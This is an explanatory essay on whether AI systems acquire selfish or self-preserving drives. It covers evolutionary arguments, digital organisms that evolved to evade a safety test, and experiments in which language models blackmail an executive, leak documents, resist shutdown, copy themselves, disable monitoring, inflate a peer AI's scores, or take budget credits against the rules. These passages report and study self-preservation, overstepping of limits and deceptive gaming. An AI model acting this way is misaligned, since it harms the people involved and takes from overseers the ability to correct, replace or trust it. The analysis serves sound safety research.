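In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The individuals in a population must differ (variation), their differences must affect how many offspring they leave (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in these respects (heredity). Suppose two versions of a program each make up half of a population, and one leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than the other. After 50 generations it makes up more than 99 percent of the population, whatever the programs do and whether or not they want anything.

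*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competing AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems, and users adapt them further. New systems resemble old ones because even developers who train a network from scratch reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems spread more than others because more people adopt or imitate them.

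Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects this process to make AI selfish even if nobody designs it to be. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which lets them mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. In his main example for AI, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that convinces its overseers that an off switch is a needless liability will stay in use longer.

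Hendrycks also uses web browsers to show that evolution can happen outside biology, and they are a good test of his conclusion. Chrome spread at the expense of Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. For a time, users could not remove Internet Explorer from their computers, which helped it persist. But Microsoft had designed it that way for its own benefit, and the browser had no motive of any kind. Competition between products can therefore favour traits that help a product persist without giving it a desire to do so.

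"Selfish" in Hendrycks's sense also doesn't mean self-preserving. A male redback spider that somersaults onto his mate's fangs is selfish in this sense, because he fathers more young that way.

### Breeders and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but that these are only a minimum for natural selection. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, has proposed several dimensions along which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, there are plenty of small variations, and small changes in a trait make small differences to reproductive success. Success also depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, although some spread better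 than others.

AI development is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, whereas a company can take ideas from any competitor, which makes lines of descent less clear. New models can also differ greatly from the ones before them. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on foresight, since designers can predict some of the effects of a change and decide which systems to keep.

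When designers do the selecting, the outcome depends on what they want. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, but breeders have selected most dogs for docility, and they kill or refuse to breed from dogs that attack people. Belyaev's foxes lost most of their fear of humans through selective breeding too. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and made altered copies of itself.

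The essay version of *The Selfish Machine* adds that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding. Breeders began with wild animals that already defended themselves, but a language model has no wild ancestor. It may still pick up similar motives from human writing. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might want lethal AI.

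Hendrycks answers that competition will force companies to accept traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely but flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing. The aviation example is a good reply to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it fits Hendrycks's example of the lawbreaking agent less well. Plane crashes kill passengers, so airlines lose customers over them. If an agent breaks the law to make money for its owner, other people bear the harm, and the owner may be happy with it.

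A model that understood how its developers choose between systems might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that a model would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to an explanation based on natural selection, but a model could have another reason to deceive its developers. If it had a goal that they would remove, hiding the goal would help the model achieve it. The same instrumental reasoning leads Omohundro's chess robot to resist being unplugged.

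Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be "feral" if they copied themselves without human supervision, with some variation between copies, and competed for computing power and money. They expect that, over many generations, such systems would come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they doubt that blind selection would last even then, because highly intelligent systems could plan their own evolution.

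Planned evolution could also go wrong, and faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary natural selection with a process in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. In its model, every individual chooses one of two actions, and only those who choose the right one for that generation reproduce. If the first action is right with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. If p is 0.8 but the agents' own test gives 0.5 the highest score, more searching brings them to 0.5 sooner, and there the lineage typically grows about 18 percent less per generation than it could. In this model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, though it may take a long time.

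### Markets, training and self-copying

People who say that AI "evolves" may have any of three processes in mind.

| Process | What it copies | Measure of fitness | Reward for persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between products | Designs, data, methods and trained networks | Adoption by customers and developers | Only if it keeps people using the product |
| Reinforcement learning within one training run | Nothing, since a single network changes | The score for each attempt | Only if carrying on leads to a higher score |
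| Self-replication | The network, or instructions for making one | The number of copies that make further copies | Only if it leads to more copies |

Reinforcement learning has almost the same mathematics as natural selection. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 10 percent of its attempts and by method B in the other 90 percent. A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, so the average is 0.55. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the share x of each method changes at a rate proportional to

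x × (its score − the average score)

This is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for A and 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.045 for B, so A gains exactly what B loses. Biologists use the same formula, the replicator equation, for types of animal that leave different numbers of offspring.

But A and B are ways of behaving, and they compete only for a share of one network's attempts. If a run scores nothing when someone interrupts it, and the model can prevent the interruption, training can reward the model for preventing it. If giving up early scores better, training rewards that instead.

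Scoring can even reward self-destruction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a program that researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved to play the video game Q\*bert. The program evolved to lure an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which earned points for the kill. Because of a bug, the game did not count this as losing a life, so the program kept killing itself for points until time ran out.

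AI training also differs from natural selection in how variation arises. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares training a neural network to a single strong round of selection, which starts from random connection strengths and has no built-in way of producing new variation. This applies more to the connection strengths than to behaviour, since a model in reinforcement learning keeps trying new actions. In either case, there is no population of networks in which those that avoid destruction leave more descendants.

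In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a chatbot in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. He quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive. Boudry's argument is broadly right but too strong. Developers sometimes train new models on users' ratings of old ones, so a chatbot that flatters its users can make its successors more flattering. This feedback still depends on the developers, who can stop it if they notice.

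Boudry also concludes that current systems have no goals of their own, but this doesn't follow from the absence of such a loop. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he dismisses the instrumental argument as resting on "contested assumptions." Some of its assumptions are contested, but the argument doesn't require the agent to reproduce.

### Parasites in a computer

Programs that copy themselves come much closer to biological evolution, and researchers have studied them for more than thirty years. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer he designed for such programs. He started with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray set no goal for the programs. They competed for memory and processing time, and occasional errors introduced variation.

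Shorter programs that copied themselves faster soon appeared. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that parasites came next, which were programs that could not reproduce without other programs. Some programs became immune to the parasites, and others, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. Later, some programs could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats invaded these groups.

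None of these programs had a survival instinct, and they had little chance of surviving long in Tierra. The University of Delaware's Messenger explains that a "reaper" removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, to make room for new ones. Programs spread if they left many copies before the reaper removed them.

In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Chris Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept. He developed a similar system called Avida, which *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes as the most widely used software for such research. Charles Ofria, who helped create Avida, once tried to stop its organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate began to rise again because organisms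 had evolved that reacted to the test's particular inputs. They stopped copying themselves during the test and copied quickly everywhere else. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, organisms evolved that sped up only some of the time, so some passed by luck.

These organisms were short lists of instructions that could not know about the test, though an observer might say they knew and hid from it. The mutants that survived were the ones that happened to stay still during the test. So evolved programs can defeat a safety check without fearing deletion or knowing that it could happen.

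*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another case, in which researchers evolved small robots to find food and avoid poison. The robots could switch on a blue light, and some came to treat blue as a sign of food. Competing robots then evolved to light up next to the poison. This was domestication by Boudry and Friederich's standard, because the researchers chose what to reward and controlled which robots reproduced, yet it still produced deceptive signals that nobody had asked for. Control over reproduction is therefore weaker protection than the example of dogs suggests, particularly when the systems compete with one another.

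### Self-replicating language models

*Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But Müller, Szathmáry and Steels are more worried about both. Their main argument, summarised in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also think AI is a harder case than livestock, because farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape. Nor would a system have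 to be very intelligent to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

Boudry replies that AI is still fully domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve.

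Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying alone isn't evolution. A model that copies its own file makes a perfect copy, so selection has no variation to act on. Hintze, who studies artificial life, therefore tested language models that reproduce with errors. Each model outputs the text of a program, which serves as its genome. The program trains a new model to output the same text, and any mistakes in the output are mutations. The models were tiny, with at most about 1.2 million connections, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genomes.

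Hintze started one population of 100 with a model that copied its genome exactly only about 5.5 percent of the time. Each model had a fixed amount of computation for training itself and producing offspring. After 16 generations, the average rate of exact copying was 92 percent, mostly because of two mutations that had spread to every working model. No individual lasted beyond its own generation, so staying in existence brought no advantage.

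In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its model replicated very quickly, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. The selection had no foresight, so it favoured this mutant even though its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Large models are a long way from evolving like this. Hintze found that even for one of the smallest ordinary language models, teaching a successor took days of computing and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. When small models copied and mutated their own connections instead, the populations collapsed, stopped changing, or improved a little and then stalled. Hintze did not test another method, in which a model copies its file and then trains the copy on a text that changes from one generation to the next. This would take much less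 computing than teaching a successor from scratch and would still allow variation, so it is probably the method most worth monitoring. For now, a large model spreading in secret would be easy to detect because of the computing power it needs.

Premise 3 therefore holds for today's AI systems in the sense that matters to the argument. People select them, but no long contest between self-copying systems has shaped them. The premise holds only as long as people control the copying, and both sides want people to keep that control. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve, and there is no agreed way to do this yet.

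## How AI models behave when faced with shutdown or replacement

If the argument from evolution is right, a language model should let people switch it off unless someone has deliberately trained it not to. Researchers test this by giving models a job, usually in a fictional company, and then giving them information that they are about to be shut down or replaced. Some models have responded with blackmail, lies and sabotage. All of this is self-preserving behaviour, but its cause is disputed.

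### Four possible explanations

A model that resists shutdown might have a survival drive, or only an instrumental motive, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. If the user has told it both to finish a job and to accept a shutdown, it might be unsure what the user wants. It might also be playing out a story. Pretraining teaches a network to continue text, and if the text is about an AI that learns it will be shut down, a likely continuation is that the AI fights back. Quanta Magazine takes this view and compares chatbots to improvising actors, who go along with whatever scene they are given.

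| Explanation | Resistance should continue when | Resistance should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Survival drive | The task is finished, or a successor would do it just as well | Something the model wants more is at stake |
| Instrumental motive | Shutdown would keep the model from its goal | Shutdown costs the goal nothing |
| Ambiguous instructions | Two instructions conflict | The user makes clear which comes first |
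| Playing out a story | The situation resembles fiction about AI | The situation is dull and ordinary |

These explanations can overlap. A weak survival drive might never show in a model whose tendency to obey instructions is stronger. A model playing the role of an AI with a goal might also reason that its character must avoid shutdown to achieve that goal.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

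The best-known test is from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI that monitors a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is turning away from that goal and that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex later that day with a system that has the opposite goal. They also show that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times with each of 16 models, and most of the models threatened to expose the affair in at least some runs.

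Anthropic then separated the two pressures on the model. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its successor had exactly the same priorities and simply performed better. In another, the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in use, but the company's plans conflicted with its goal and a supposed rival firm asked it for confidential documents. The results for five of the models show how much they differed:

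| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaked documents, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

GPT-4.1 behaved as an agent with a purely instrumental motive would. It stopped blackmailing Kyle when its successor shared its priorities, and it leaked documents to serve its goal even when its own future was safe. Claude Opus 4 usually still blackmailed Kyle when its successor shared its priorities, as an agent with a survival drive might. But its written reasoning, like that of other models, leaves the motive uncertain. Some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the successor's priorities, and some cited Kyle's affair as a reason to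 distrust him. Others immediately wrote statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspects a combination of causes.

The leaks are easier to interpret because self-preservation gave the model no reason to leak anything. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight assigned goals, some of them direct opposites, but in only 2 percent of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was one leak.

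These rates are weak evidence of how often models would do such things in real workplaces. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and it removed the alternatives. For example, Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. It was also easy to guess that the affair was included as material for blackmail. In an even more contrived version, Kyle was trapped in a server room and the model could stop help from reaching him. Seven of the ten models in that test let him die in more than half of their runs.

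Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real. It wrote that the situation was real in about a fifth of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of those. When it wrote that it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 6.5 percent of runs. This counts against deliberate play-acting, because a model knowingly playing along with a test would probably misbehave most when it recognised the test. The network may still have been continuing a story without treating it as one, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

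Prompts that stress the goal can also produce much of the resistance. The chatbot in Hinton's story, which had orders to achieve its goal at all costs, was taking part in a test by Apollo Research. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model tried to copy itself in only about 2 percent of Apollo's tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent. The second figure fell to less than 1 percent without the forceful instructions. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that sabotage and scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not emphasise the goal. These findings are consistent with an instrumental motive, but also with a model playing the role its prompt suggests.

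### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran a much simpler test in 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems and were told partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied, according to Chin.

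Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted: a model that accepts the shutdown cannot finish the maths the user also asked for. They built a similar test and measured how often Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight on to the step that would shut it down. It did so in 7 percent of runs with no advance warning and in 84 percent when they told it to allow a shutdown. When they told it that allowing a shutdown took precedence over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

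In another version, the shutdown came only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three again complied every time. An agent with a strong survival drive would have had as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before.

Gemini's reasoning also gave some evidence that it was playing out a story, or at least a puzzle. In a third of the runs where it did not comply immediately, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With an advance warning, there were fewer such runs, but 89 percent of them included this possibility.

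Clearer instructions would also reduce resistance in a model that was never confused. A model might understand that shutdown would stop it from finishing the maths, but care more about explicit orders than about the maths. It would then resist when its orders left room for resistance and comply when they didn't. So the experiment shows only that, in this test, these models had no motive strong enough to override a clear instruction. They may still have had an instrumental motive to avoid shutdown. Despite their disagreement, Palisade's researchers and Nanda both attribute the resistance mainly to the models' pursuit of the task rather than to a wish to survive.

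In October 2025, Palisade reported that its own clearer instructions had reduced resistance in most models, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with the shutdown in about 90 percent of runs, and OpenAI's models still showed some resistance. Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, whereas a similar warning had made no difference in the Google DeepMind experiment. The wording may account for some of the disagreement. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's new instructions in their own test, they worked less well than the pair's own instructions. But they did not test Grok 4, and ambiguity is unlikely to explain a 90 percent rate under instructions that explicitly put shutdown first.

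### Models as judges of their own replacement

Blackmail and sabotage are extreme, and developers train models to avoid them. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, by Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), tests for a subtler form of self-preservation. In each test case, a company asks a model whether to replace an AI system with one that scores slightly better on standard tests. The researchers present each case twice, telling the model once that it is the current system and once that it is the proposed replacement. If the model recommends keeping the current system when told it is that system, but recommends the replacement when told it is the replacement, only its role can explain the change.

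Across 1,000 cases, this happened more than 40 percent of the time for 13 of the 23 models. The rate was 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned when they were the system in use, but dismissed those costs when they were the replacement.

Some reluctance to switch is reasonable when the gain is small, so Migliarini and colleagues also had each model judge the same cases as an outsider. With small gains, models in the outsider role often chose the old system too. As the gains grew, they moved towards the new one, but the models most affected by their role still favoured the old one when they were cast as the system in use. Over all the cases, their verdicts as the replacement were closer to their outsider verdicts than their verdicts as the system in use were, so the bias was mostly resistance to being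 replaced.

But the model was never at risk, because the system in use existed only in the prompt, with made-up scores, and the model had no more connection to it than to its rival. A lawyer who argues for opposite sides on the same day isn't defending her own life in either case. The results therefore fit a model that plays its assigned part at least as well as they fit one with a survival drive.

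The bias depended heavily on the prompt. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 showed it in 77 percent of cases, but in 32 percent when instructed to accept replacement. The same instruction reduced the bias from 33 percent to 3 percent in a version that reasons at length before answering. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one also reduced the bias in both versions. Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as resistance to a break in identity. A more ordinary explanation is that switching to a modified version of the same system is usually less risky.

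Six models still showed the bias when the old system was a known security risk, at rates between 31 and 78 percent. Another test used the models' real names and benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any model, including those with worse results, so its low score on the main test may reflect deference more than good judgment.

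### Protecting another model

In a study published in March 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and their colleagues at two Californian universities found that models also protect other models from shutdown. A survival drive would not lead them to do this, because it concerns one's own survival. Each of the seven models tested had to evaluate another AI or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. The prompts neither asked the models to prevent the shutdown nor stressed the importance of any goal.

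All seven models protected the other AI at least some of the time. Some inflated its scores, interfered with its shutdown or saved a copy of it elsewhere. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved a copy in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task as unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal.

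The study also measured how often models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1 percent of trials when no other AI was involved and in 31 percent when one was. The 1 percent rate is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it should stay on because its peer would otherwise "lose its partner."

Song says her team does not know why models protect their peers. The team suggests it might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents," or something like solidarity among AIs (Fortune, 2026). A later replication with five of the models confirmed that models protect their peers, especially peers they have worked well with, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose his job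 after a bad review. The four models in that comparison protected the human about as much as they protected the AI, which makes solidarity a less likely explanation.

None of the four explanations was designed for this behavior. Two do not fit it, because the other AI's survival did not help the model with its task and the instructions did not conflict. The models may have been playing out a story about loyal colleagues, or training may have extended a habit of kindness too far. The latter may be the simplest explanation, given how the models treated the human employee.

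### A simulation with food and poison

The most direct evidence claimed for a survival instinct in language models comes from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). In this experiment, language models controlled creatures on a grid that used up energy, died when it ran out, and could share energy or kill one another for it. When two creatures were starving side by side, those run by GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, while those run by Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent. In another test, the model had to cross a zone of deadly poison to fetch treasure, and several models that had reliably fetched it along a safe path now mostly held back.

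The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model and condition, and 83.3 percent means five of them. The prompt told the models that they would "die" without energy and could "kill" others to get it, which encourages a story about survival. When one added sentence told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell from five in six to one in six. Masumori and Ikegami infer that GPT-4o had treated the original situation as real, but a standing drive probably would not weaken so much because of one sentence.

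Another problem with the poison test is that an agent could sensibly turn back just because dying on the way would stop it from collecting the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, walked into the poison every time.

### Rule-breaking in ordinary office work

The experiments so far involve threats, dramatic choices or assigned roles. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) removed most of these elements. It tested ten models on seven computer tasks that an office assistant might get, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before its machine goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The researchers varied one condition at a time and recorded what the models did to the files and systems, without relying on what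 the models wrote about their motives.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with the model's continuation, and in some runs the rules allowed the shortcut, so this figure doesn't measure resistance to shutdown. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

Whether models took the shortcut depended most on whether the honest route worked. In the basic version of the tasks, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Raising the stakes to "critical" made no difference on average, and adding existential language lowered the rate by only 0.5 points. That language should have had more effect if the models were playing a dramatic role or feared for their lives. Even when the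 shortcut was allowed, models took it 7.6 points less often if it did not help with the task.

In one of the budget tasks, for example, the team was still 500 credits short after every approved measure. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team without the finance department's approval and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

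Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other AI models review the 86 cases, which confirmed that the model had taken a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. These look more like attempts to avoid leaving a task incomplete than like plots. In a follow-up on three tasks with the honest route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

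Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned that the task might be a test, although models may suspect this without writing it down. The tasks were also short and involved no real people or lasting consequences, and the behaviour alone cannot prove why a model took a shortcut. But the comparison between blocked and open routes is the best evidence so far that models break rules because doing so helps them complete a task. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their test was scored.

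### How newer models score

Recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original blackmail test, where Claude Opus 4 reached 96 percent. Chin attributes at least part of the improvement to training on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic published the scenario and its methods in 2025, so newer models may recognise it. Anthropic has also found other bad behaviour in tests of autonomous agents, including tampering with code and helping with fraud. Chin suspects that this behaviour comes from the same motive in a different form, but that is speculative, since helping a user commit fraud does not protect the model.

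Newer models don't always behave better. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict depending on its role about three times as often as GPT-5.1 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 16.7 percent of the office runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. These differences between companies and versions suggest that resistance depends heavily on training choices and doesn't simply rise with intelligence. Developers have since replaced even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger models.

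### What the results rule out

Several models seem unlikely to have a strong survival drive, at least in the situations researchers have tested. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always accepted shutdown when their task was done or the instructions put shutdown first, although OpenAI's models still showed some resistance under Palisade's instructions. Gemini 3 Pro rarely protected itself when no other AI was involved. The best evidence for a strong drive is that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when its successor had the same priorities, but this could have come from distrust of the successor or from following the story set up by the test. Almost all of these results are compatible with a weak drive that gives way to instructions, and behavioural tests may never rule one out.

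Ambiguous instructions account for much of what Palisade first observed, but not for the blackmail. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent, which is still too high to be explained by misunderstanding. The idea that models are acting out a story explains why a word such as "game" or an assigned role can matter so much. It doesn't explain as well why a model would take credits from another team's budget in a routine task, or why existential language wouldn't change its behavior.

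An instrumental motive fits both the leaked documents and the blocked office tasks, although it cannot explain why models protect their peers. It also weakens premise 4 more than the other explanations do, because it requires neither an evolutionary history nor a developer who wanted the model to resist. It is unclear how far it applies to Grok 4, whose 90 percent rate could come from a survival drive or from an unusually strong tendency to finish the maths. Testing the model with a shutdown after it has handed in its answers would help to tell which.

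## What AI models take over from human writing, including fear

A model that resists shutdown because it is playing out a story must have learned the story somewhere, and people wrote most of its pretraining text. An adopted child can pick up her adoptive parents' accent without sharing their genes. If a language model similarly picks up the motives of the people who wrote its training text, as Russell expects, premise 4 is false.

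Human writing describes both people who fear death and imagined machines that do. A model could learn self-preservation from a hostage's memoir or from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The source matters in practice because developers could filter stories about AI out of the training data far more easily than the human fear of death.

### Predicting a frightened character

Suppose a model in pretraining reaches a scene where a woman hears someone forcing her back door. She might hide or call the police if she is frightened, or shout to ask whether her husband has forgotten his keys if she isn't. To predict the next sentence well, the model has to represent whether she is afraid, even if the word "afraid" never appears. Training therefore favours an internal pattern that links frightening situations to what frightened people do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make the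 same point about angry customers and desperate fictional characters in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

Post-training then gives the model a character to play. Anthropic can train Claude to be helpful and honest, but it cannot specify what Claude should do in every situation. Where the training gives no guidance, the model may fall back on what it learned about how characters behave, including under threat, so the assistant could act fearfully without anyone having decided that it should. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

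### Training models without stories about AI

To test whether writing about AI affects a model, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion connections each that differed only in the writing about AI in their training text. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text with documents about AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL removed, which made up about 9 percent of it. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

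Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices in scenarios the synthetic documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
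| Ordinary, without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text chose the good action only slightly more often than chance. The rise from 45 to 51 percent is weak evidence that bad examples do harm, especially since it did not appear in the other scenarios. The effect of good examples is much clearer. Removing text about AI also helped, but the model still made a fair number of bad choices, which could come from random choice or from training text about people.

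After all four models went through the same post-training, the differences between them shrank but did not disappear. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a large model would act as an agent.

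### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic has also investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
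- Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by behaving like the AIs that usually appear in such stories.

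The effect of changing the AI's name supports this. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently improved the character Claude more than the other characters the network could play. The model still misbehaved quite often as Claude, though.

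Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, worked at least as well. The model is unlikely to have learned the right answer to the blackmail test by copying those conversations.

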